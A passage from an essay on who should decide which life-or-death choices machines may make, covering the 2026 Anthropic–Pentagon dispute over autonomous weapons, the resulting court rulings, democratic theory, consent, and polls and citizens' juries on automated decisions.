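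The rise of roughly 240 times exaggerates the change. The new figure combines spending on all unmanned systems, and the group would have up to five years to spend it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, gives a breakdown of $53.6 billion:

| Purpose | Billion dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 | 32% |
| Defence against unmanned systems | 14.4 | 27% |
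| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 | 8% |

Less than a tenth is specifically for autonomy, and most of the equipment could keep a human operator. But the number of drones creates pressure to delegate. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told an army conference that the department would be dealing with hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones this year and millions in later years. He also asked for about $50 billion in one-off funding, which may overlap with the earlier request. Fox News reports that some Pentagon programmes aim to let a single operator direct several systems. If one person directs 20 drones and each finds a target within the same ten minutes, she has an average of 30 seconds for each decision. Congress can approve the purchase of the drones without voting on how much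 time operators should have to decide.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic and the American government did argue openly about delegation. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But the company could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

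The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

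Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The government had never publicly used this label against an American company. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit.

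Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's commentary that criticises the second ruling, explains the majority's reasoning. The two courts applied different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted.

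| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law require a hostile supplier? | It concerns sabotage by an adversary, and Anthropic did not fit the definition | No, the power to "otherwise manipulate" the product is enough |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | Not once the military had installed it | It trains the model and could supply altered updates |
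| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because contract talks had failed |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | National security made the matter urgent, and a response would have changed nothing |

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic's victory in California concerned a different designation, so it did not lift the one that the D.C. Circuit upheld. National Law Review advises contractors to treat that designation as still in force.

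On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

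### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority and reliability in war. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, but not the head of a software company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said the company had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call it in real time to request an exception to its limits. An officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval. Thayer (2026) makes a narrower objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier whose product is essential to a mission should not keep control over lawful uses of it.

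Anthropic said it accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". It argued that it knew better than its customers how Claude fails, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Amodei did not rule out lethal autonomous weapons permanently, and said they might prove critical for national defence. Anthropic also argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough from surveillance, because existing law was not written for what AI now makes possible. It said that, like any seller, it was free to refuse a use it thought wrong, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

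Despite the insults, the two sides agree on some points. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier, and Thayer accepts that Anthropic was free to walk away. They disagree about whether a company can remain a military supplier while forbidding certain lawful uses, and whether the government can do more than switch suppliers. Neither ruling settles whether a machine should decide whom to kill. The immediate stakes were also smaller than the argument implied. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading model, in an autonomous weapon.

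A single company's refusal has limited effect if others will sell. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. However, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or conduct mass domestic surveillance. In a leaked memo, Amodei had dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater". If every leading supplier insisted on the same limits and could enforce them, the Pentagon would have to accept them, build its own models or force a company to comply with its demands.

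Each side's preferred arrangement has a serious weakness. A company can change its terms whenever its owners or interests change, and the public cannot vote it out. An "all lawful uses" term restrains the Pentagon only as much as the law does. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons, subject to its loose standard of human judgment, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive on its own as long as it notifies Congress within 30 days. Some members of Congress have proposed bills, but as of April 2026 Congress had passed no law on the Pentagon's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

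## Should a society decide this deliberately, and who has the right to decide?

Anthropic and the Pentagon argued over who should set limits on military AI, but neither had asked the public. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, thinks both sides had a point but wants Congress to decide. He objects mainly to a defence secretary and a chief executive bargaining over rules that could change if either were replaced. Others would rather let hospitals, courts and regulators work through such questions one at a time.

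A society decides deliberately when a body with the authority to decide openly considers which life-or-death decisions machines may make, and then commits to an answer. The answer can be yes, as it was in 2024 when Britain's Parliament passed a law allowing self-driving cars and told ministers to aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene as saying that people don't mind machines making decisions, but "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions".

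### Why good results may not be enough

Slater (2025) argues in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI* that a political decision needs authorisation as well as good results. In an example similar to one he uses, an office assistant orders new furniture without asking his employer. She would have picked the same desks, but she may still feel wronged because the choice was hers. Slater also imagines an AI called Landru that writes better laws than politicians do and follows public opinion more closely. Eventually voters decide in a referendum to hand all lawmaking to it. Slater thinks they have lost something even if they would have wanted every law Landru makes.

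On his account, a people governs itself only if it makes enough of its own important decisions to be responsible for how things turn out. One vote can't achieve that, so the public needs a regular say. It also has to understand roughly what it is approving and why, which rules out a program whose reasons nobody can explain. Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, objects that an explanation alone isn't enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed".

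Slater is writing about laws, and his argument doesn't extend to every machine. A town doesn't need to vote on its surgeons' instruments, but a rule for allocating the last intensive-care bed ranks its residents against each other. If the hospital's purchasing office buys a program that maximises years of life, the residents haven't chosen to put the woman of 34 ahead of the woman of 71, even if most of them would have, so they can fairly disown the rule if it later seems cruel.

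The families who lose under a rule also need a reason to put up with it. The hospital can't just tell them they are mistaken, since no fact shows which ranking is right. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed in 1997 that health insurers who limit care should publish their reasons, use only reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and let patients appeal. Families may still think such a rule is wrong, but they know why they lost and can try to change it, neither of which is possible when the ranking is hidden in purchased software.

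A society can also decide more easily before everyone depends on the machine, as Collingridge warned. Sorota cites the Dutch benefits system, in which automated checks contributed to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families. The scandal helped bring down the government in 2021, so a democracy can change course late, though it can't undo deaths the way it can repay money.

### The case for trial and error

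Researchers in Sweden tested whether AI would help radiologists find more cancers or only make them recall more healthy women. They used it in screening some of the women and counted the results, which voters could not have known in advance. Hospitals can run many such trials at once, drop the programs that fail and copy the ones that work, whereas a national decision applies one answer everywhere. Judges also learn from individual cases, because each lawsuit brings details that no lawmaker foresaw.

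A vote can also keep a mistake in place, because politicians hesitate to reopen a question that voters have just answered. In 1959 Swiss men voted two to one against letting women vote in federal elections, and they did not reverse that decision until 1971.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In the earlier example, people make 200 fatal errors a year and a machine would make 100, so each year of delay means 100 more deaths. But at the start nobody can be sure the machine is better. Suppose it might instead cause 300 deaths a year, and two years of small trials would show which figure is right. The table gives total deaths over ten years, leaving out the trials themselves.

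| Choice | If the machine is better | If the machine is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two years, then choose correctly | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Adopt now, with no way back for ten years | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Adopt now, and withdraw after a year if it is worse | 1,000 | 2,100 |

If the machine is better, waiting leads to 200 more deaths. If the machine is worse and the hospital can't withdraw it, waiting saves 1,000 lives, so it makes sense to wait unless the chance that the machine is better exceeds five in six. If the hospital can withdraw the machine after a year, waiting saves only 100 lives if the machine is worse, and adopting it now makes sense once that chance exceeds one in three. How long to deliberate therefore depends heavily on how quickly someone would notice a bad machine and be able to remove it.

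Opponents of a society-wide decision add that elected governments and their regulators are already responsible for deciding. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that involving more people in more decisions about AI duplicates existing institutions and uses up resources in ways that create new injustices. He would rather democratize the agencies that already make these decisions. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common arguments against democratic control rest on misconceptions, though they accept that such control may have drawbacks.

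Himmelreich's point about duplication is strongest in medicine, where American regulators have had the power to review devices since 1976. It is weaker for American military AI, where DefenseScoop (2026) describes a policy vacuum.

Anyone who wants a society-wide decision on some use of AI should have to show either that the use involves a choice of values that no accountable body has openly made, or that it would be hard to undo. Those who prefer trial and error should have to show that somebody is counting the errors and has the power to stop the use. The Swedish trial meets this second requirement, but armies that use attack drones do not, since none of them publishes comparable counts.

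### Comparing the possible deciders

The main candidates differ in what entitles them to decide, what they know, what they want and who can hold them to account.

| Decider | Mandate | Knowledge | Interests | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | None from the public | Know best how their systems fail, but may not see how customers use them | Sales and reputation | Customers, shareholders and lawsuits |
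| Executive and military | Comes through elections | Know operations best | Winning, speed and freedom to act | Elections and oversight, both weakened by secrecy |
| Courts | To apply existing law | Detailed, but about one case | Little direct stake | Published reasons and appeals |
| Legislatures | To make general rules | Depend on advisers | Re-election, and donors' goodwill | Elections |
| Citizens voting directly | The most direct | Little, unless they get time and evidence | Their own, which may conflict with a minority's | None, except that they can vote again |

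Companies influence these decisions even though they have no mandate to make them. The designer of a self-driving car decides how a large number of cars will behave, which no single driver does (LSE, 2021). Rozenshtein wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the Pentagon a fighter jet and then say which missions it could fly.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" on similar grounds. Lawfare quotes him as saying that Congress writes the bills, the president signs them and agencies comply, so no company should add rules of its own. That would be a good argument if Congress had passed a law on the question, but it hasn't, so the Pentagon was defending its own discretion more than a decision by voters' representatives.

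*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) gives a reason not to leave the choice to the executive alone. If a few AI systems did the work of a whole government department, their design would matter as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate already has to confirm. O'Keefe proposes prohibiting AI by default in some sensitive government work. To use it there, the president would have to submit a particular system to Congress, with its test results, safeguards and permitted users. Congress could then approve the system, with an expiry date if necessary.

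O'Keefe thinks judging one system would be easier for lawmakers than writing rules for every future one. His critics might answer that Congress is deadlocked and knows little about AI. He calls such worries reasonable and proposes an expert office with staff for each party, but admits that this probably wouldn't get Congress to act. Deadlock now leaves the executive free to do much as it likes. Under O'Keefe's plan, deadlock would keep a machine out of use, and lives would be lost if the machine were better than the people it would replace.

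Senators have started to propose rules. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills from May and June 2026. Nearly all would require some form of human control, but none fully defines it. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require evidence that an AI system that uses force makes no more errors than trained human operators. A better system could pass this test, but an early version of Maven would have failed it. Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

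Courts are less suited to setting the rules. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* compares a sport's governing body, which writes the rules, with a referee, who applies them. Judges usually act like the referee, though a constitution can let them order lawmakers to act or stop lawmakers from acting.

German judges have done both over intensive care. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) ruled that lawmakers had to protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care runs short, but left them to choose how. Parliament then told doctors to go by patients' short-term chance of survival, which would give the bed to the man of 58 in the earlier example. Fourteen doctors sued, according to the law firm Heuking (2025). The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) reports that the court struck down the law in a ruling published in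 November 2025, because it infringed health workers' freedom of occupation and the federal parliament lacked the power to pass it.

In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's disability commissioners complained that the judges had ruled on formal grounds without considering the substance, and asked the states to agree on common rules. Nearly four years after the first ruling, Germany again had no national rule. People who agree that elected lawmakers should decide can still disagree about whether national or state lawmakers should do it.

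Direct votes would avoid relying on politicians, whom many Americans distrust. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, suggests the public should set the values and priorities, and experts should work out how to apply them. But experts can change a value while applying it, for example by choosing which errors to count. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* raises a long-standing worry that referendums can destabilise democratic institutions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a people has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it. They conclude that AI summaries of public opinion may guide a decision but should never bind anyone. If they are right, whoever words the question and picks the options has some power over any answer citizens give.

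These bodies can share the work. American law lets Congress delegate decisions to expert agencies if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, but Congress must be explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. Caputo suggests treating delegation to AI similarly, and lists the military's autonomous use of AI among the matters that people might keep for themselves. A legislature could choose which decisions to delegate and how many errors to tolerate, a regulator could test each system, and courts could protect individuals. Legislatures have the best claim to choose which decisions to delegate, because voters can replace their members and a later legislature can repeal the law. That claim is much weaker when the people at risk live abroad.

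### Who can consent

Someone who freely accepts a machine's decision about her own life has little reason to complain that nobody held a vote. But she has to know that a machine will decide and be able to refuse without losing too much.

| Case | Who bears the risk | Who can consent | Who has a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program reads a scan | The patient | The patient, if she can ask for a doctor instead | The patient, if she is an adult citizen |
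| A driverless taxi crosses a city | The passenger and everyone nearby | The passenger | Most residents, but not children or many visitors |
| A program allocates the last intensive-care bed | Every patient who needs it | Few, since many are unconscious | Most of the patients, though seldom on this question |
| An insurer's program ends payment for care | The insured patient | The patient, if the plan tells her and she can choose another | Most patients |
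| An autonomous weapon attacks abroad | Civilians and soldiers near the target | Almost none of them | The attacking state's citizens |

Gene Lokken had hardly agreed to let a program decide when his care should end, since his health plan had promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would decide. In other cases, only some of the people at risk have consented. A passenger who gets into a driverless taxi accepts the risk for herself but has no authority to accept it for pedestrians.

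The pedestrian never agreed to human drivers either. The law lets them impose some risk on her because roads are useful and because she can vote for the people who make the rules. Her lack of consent is therefore no stronger an objection to robotaxis than to human drivers. Someone still has to justify the risk in another way, and the easiest would be with good evidence that the robotaxi endangers her less than the car it replaces.

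An unconscious patient may have left instructions, and if she didn't, doctors can consider what she would probably want. This helps them choose a treatment for her alone, but not decide who gets the last bed, because all three patients probably want it.

Consent can also count against a human-only rule. If a program reads scans better than the available doctors, a patient may want the program to decide. A law that reserved the decision for doctors would override her choice about her own body. When the result affects nobody else, the simplest answer is to let patients choose between a doctor and a program, provided that hospitals can offer both.

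A vote is a different kind of consent. Residents who voted against robotaxis have not agreed to them, but they had an equal say and can try to win next time. Civilians under drone attack had no such vote.

### Giving everyone affected a say

The all-affected principle holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The Swiss vote of 1959 on women's suffrage shows its appeal, because only men could take part. The principle is hard to apply, though, because a large decision might affect almost anyone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded from this in 2007 that nearly everybody in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

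A narrower principle gives a say only to people bound by a state's laws. It would keep electorates manageable, but it would exclude the children at the Minab school in Iran who died in an American attack, because they had no duty to obey American law. O'Keefe's plan has a similar limit. He wants to protect the American constitutional order, so his examples of work that should need approval are mainly domestic, such as criminal investigations and military deployments inside the United States.

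A country at war will not let its enemy's population vote on its weapons, but it can still count foreign deaths when it sets standards for those weapons. One of the Senate bills, by Adam Schiff, would require the Pentagon to test weapons in settings with a realistic civilian presence. This would give foreign civilians some protection but no say in the decision, and American lawmakers could later remove that protection. In a treaty negotiation, the civilians' own government can speak for them, although it may represent them badly.

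Future people can't vote or negotiate, and they have interests on both sides. If doctors lose the skill to work without a program, the next generation may have no real choice but to keep it. If lawmakers ban a program that would have improved with use, some of that generation may die for lack of it. An expiry date or the regular votes that Slater wants would give them a chance to decide for themselves. But an expiry date is of little use if nobody can still do the work without the program, so a legislature would also need to pay some people to keep practising.

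### What a majority may not give away

Even a vote that included everyone could be unfair to some of them. In the earlier example, a machine halved total deaths but quadrupled the risk for 1,000 of the 10,000 people. If everyone voted for the option that was safer for them, the machine would win by nine to one. Any of the 1,000 could accept the extra risk for herself, but it is much harder to see how the other 9,000 could accept it for her.

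A 2005 German law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if that was the only way to stop an attack on other people. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's constitutional court held that the law violated the right to life and human dignity insofar as it allowed the killing of innocent people on board. The judges reasoned that the state would be using the passengers as mere objects to save others. The law would have been void anyway because the federal government lacked the power to make it, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

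The ruling would be too strict if it were applied to the 1,000 and forbade every transfer of risk. Most countries let ambulances drive through red lights, which endangers some pedestrians to save patients. People accept this partly because the extra risk is small and anyone might need the ambulance. The German law concerned particular passengers whom the state would kill on purpose. The machine's errors fall in between, because nobody intends them, but everyone can know in advance which group will suffer most of them.

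A court could reasonably stop a majority from imposing that fourfold risk, especially if humans could keep deciding for the 1,000 while the machine decided for everyone else. If that weren't possible, the court would have to weigh 100 lives saved a year against a serious wrong to a minority, and the German ruling doesn't settle how to do that.

The same limit applies to a majority that prefers human decisions. Suppose healthy voters allow only doctors to diagnose a rare disease because they dislike the idea of a machine doing it, and more people with the disease die as a result. People with the disease could object, much as the 1,000 did, that others had voted to put them at risk.

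## What do people say when they are asked, and after they have deliberated?

Healthy voters could force human diagnosis on people with a rare disease only if enough of them preferred human decisions. In polls, most people do, especially when the decision is whether to kill. Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults online for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79 per cent said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Democrats and Republicans gave that answer equally often. Only 21 per cent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 per cent would research them but not deploy them.

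Opposition extends beyond the United States and dates back to at least 2018. In December of that year, the research company Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about the wartime use of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign that commissioned the poll, reports that 61 per cent were opposed, 22 per cent were not and 17 per cent were unsure. Opposition ranged from 37 per cent in India to 78 per cent in Turkey, and was 52 per cent in the United States.

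Americans also want people to make important civilian decisions. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, led by a team at Rutgers University. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without supervision on parole or on who gets priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent would not use AI at all, even to provide information. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population.

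### How much depends on the question

In March 2026 Morning Consult polled another 2,200 American adults, this time for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger safeguards on AI. The table gives three results from the group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

| Question | For human control | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should decisions about lethal force "involve meaningful human judgment"? | 75% | 11% | 14% |
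| Should a human operator have to approve lethal force before an AI system can take a life? | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| Should AI weapons "ever be allowed to decide on their own when to take a human life"? | 57% | 29% | 14% |

In Morning Consult's poll, 632 people said that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone to kill, but only 285 opposed a rule that an operator must approve every killing. At least 347 of the 632 therefore supported the rule or weren't sure about it, even though it would never let an AI weapon decide alone. Some of them may have wanted a general rule with exceptions, for example when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. Others may have misread the question, because it asked "do you believe" and then offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".

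Mentioning a rival also changes the answer. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation concerned with American competitiveness in technology. When Gallup asked whether the United States should develop autonomous weapons, 39 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. When it asked what the country should do if others developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. So at least 14 per cent of Americans would support developing these weapons only if a rival had done so first, much like a state in the assurance game. People can support development without supporting use. In the ITIF poll, 71 per cent agreed that the country should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and defend against them, even if it chose never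 to deploy them.

Many people who answer these polls have thought little about the subject. In the ITIF poll, 56 per cent had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and 12 per cent had heard a lot. In the Rutgers survey, 59 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but the average score for judging whether 12 statements about AI were accurate was 48 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. People who used AI every day scored 49 per cent, though 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics.

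Opinions that people have barely formed can change quickly. Ipsos asked nearly the same question about autonomous weapons in January 2017 and December 2018, and opposition in China rose by 24 percentage points between the two polls. No obvious event explains so large a change. The exact percentages in all these polls therefore deserve less trust than their direction. All three wordings in the table, as well as the ITIF question, produced majorities for human control.

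### Would people accept a more accurate machine?

The headline questions in these polls do not mention any drawback of keeping a person in charge or state how good the machine is. In the ITIF poll, 75 per cent said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Since 79 per cent wanted a human to make the final decision, at least 54 per cent must have held both views. The poll does not show how many of them would still want a human to make the final decision if the machine became reliable.

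In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) varied what people were told about an autonomous drone's accuracy. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed force fighting Boko Haram, an insurgent group in Nigeria. The force has found a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose program does. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group heard nothing about accuracy, and the others learned how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, according to data from earlier operations. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use.

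| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Share who chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| It is the same with both drones | About 13% |
| It is somewhat higher with the piloted drone | About 61% |
| It is much higher with the piloted drone | About 66% |

The last three figures are approximate because they come from applying the paper's odds ratios to the 7 per cent. The odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled when participants learned that the risks were equal, then rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone was slightly safer. Making it much safer added little, and the last difference in the table could be due to chance.

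People who are told nothing about accuracy seem to assume that the autonomous drone is less accurate. In a separate survey, 300 people estimated the risk that each drone would misidentify its target. The average was 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Many people who reject autonomous weapons in an ordinary poll may therefore expect those weapons to kill more civilians than piloted ones would.

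The participants, none of whom lived in the village, cared about more than accuracy. When the risks were equal, about 87 per cent preferred the pilot to the autonomous drone. That share fell to about 39 per cent once the drone was slightly safer, so roughly half of the participants seem to have wanted human control only if it did not increase the risk to civilians. About a third chose the pilot even when he was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may share Heyns's absolute objection, while others may not have believed the figures.

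The experiment also tested the worry that nobody would be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. The researchers told one of the equal-risk groups that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths, but this made no significant difference. They caution that a single sentence about accountable officers may have been too weak to reassure anyone. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, most thought it would be harder to hold someone legally or morally responsible for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

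A month later, the researchers measured the participants' concern for dignity by asking, for instance, whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans, and whether an automated execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. Among the 836 people who replied, those who scored high on this concern were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but many set the concern aside when the autonomous drone was safer. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, but 41 per cent thought that being killed by the program was less ethical. Many people evidently have a moral objection that they don't think of as about dignity.

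This seems to conflict with the 2018 Ipsos poll, in which 66 per cent of opponents said that autonomous weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", but Ipsos supplied that wording. Rosendorf and his colleagues let people explain their choice in their own words. Among those who were given no accuracy figures and preferred the pilot, most wrote about mistakes.

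### Evidence from outside the United States

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Participants rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention.

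The defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. This is a milder result than the 61 per cent opposition in the Ipsos poll, but the system was also described more mildly, as a defence against enemy units, with no mention of civilians. A weapon sent to hunt for people would therefore probably score lower.

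The researchers also looked at which attitudes went with support for military AI as a whole. Support was 0.45 points higher for each additional point of agreement, on a seven-point scale, that AI benefits society. A more favourable view of military force went with an increase of 0.17 points. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions made almost no difference (−0.01), because most of the six uses left a person in charge or killed nobody. The objection did go with lower support for the autonomous defence system, but the link with optimism about AI was about four times as strong (standardised coefficients of −0.17 and 0.74).

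These are correlations, and the optimism might not cause the support. If it does, public acceptance of autonomous weapons could grow as people find AI useful at work or in hospital, without anyone changing their mind about whether a machine should kill. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support, but the survey left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose people have more direct experience of these weapons or of wars fought with them.

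### When accuracy is not enough

People may also care how a machine reaches its decision. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to choose between three equally accurate AI systems for 16 kinds of task. One system could not explain its reasoning. Another explained it accurately, but the reasoning could feel foreign to a person. The third reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would and could explain how. A clear majority picked the human-like system for five kinds of task, including military targeting, medical allocation and bail. For weather forecasts, many had no preference.

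The sample was small, and the words "thoughtful" and "informed" made one option sound more attractive than the others. Participants also couldn't choose a human decider. But the survey suggests that people could oppose even an accurate machine because of how it reasons. When the researchers asked about self-driving cars and kidney allocation, over a quarter of participants called it essential that the AI decide much as they would themselves if they had enough time and information.

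Some people object to AI making certain decisions even if it would make them more accurately than people do. The clearest evidence comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs international consultations on AI. In its ninth Global Dialogue, in 2026, 1,103 people in 69 countries answered questions and voted on each other's ideas. Even on the assumption that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6 per cent said that it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 per cent that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The organisers warn that this was not a representative poll. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and all of them needed reliable internet access.

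Greater accuracy changed far more minds about the drone. One likely reason is that investigators can try to establish whether the people a drone killed were insurgents, whereas there is no agreed standard of accuracy for a prison sentence or for choosing who gets the last hospital bed. The format of the questions may matter too, because it is easier to say "never" when nobody mentions who will suffer as a result. People in the drone experiment had to choose between two ways of attacking a village, one of which put more civilians at risk.

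### What British citizens' juries chose

A citizens' jury gives people days instead of seconds to answer. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people each, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, met for five days to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made them less accurate. The jurors heard expert witnesses, discussed four scenarios and voted anonymously (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*). In each scenario they chose between three automated systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert, the second was as accurate as the expert and gave a partial explanation, and the third was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation.

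| Scenario | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors reasoned that an explanation of a wrong diagnosis is of little use to a stroke patient. One compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you have won but not the order the balls came up in. Jurors gave accuracy less weight in recruitment because they doubted that a job has one best candidate. In the criminal justice scenario, one juror didn't believe AI could detect anything as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend. Jurors also worried about bias in the data and wanted offenders to learn what they would have to change.

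So the jurors trusted accuracy most where they could see what a correct answer would be. That may explain why the kidney vote was so lopsided. The scenario was about finding a good match, and one juror called the most accurate system the fairest because it considered only whether the organ was suitable. If the system had also ranked patients, as in the intensive-care example, accuracy alone could not have decided the question.

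Every option was automated, so the votes do not show that jurors preferred a machine to a doctor. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the result. The medical scenarios had witnesses who spoke for patients, including someone waiting for a kidney, who had an obvious interest in accuracy. In the other two scenarios, the witnesses were people who would use the system, such as recruiters, rather than applicants or offenders. The trade-off between accuracy and explanation was partly an assumption, since a simple program whose decisions can be explained is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

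Trust in the institution that runs the machine matters too. In 2018 the RSA, a British charity that promotes public debate, held a four-day jury of between 25 and 29 people, funded by Google's AI company DeepMind. *Democratising decisions about technology*, the RSA's report, describes broad support for automated decisions in the National Health Service, which the jurors trusted, and much more concern about facial recognition by the police, whom they trusted less. The jurors still wanted a person to oversee significant decisions. In an accompanying YouGov poll of 2,074 British adults, 60 per cent opposed automated decisions in recruitment and criminal justice.

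### The 2026 sessions on AI in British healthcare

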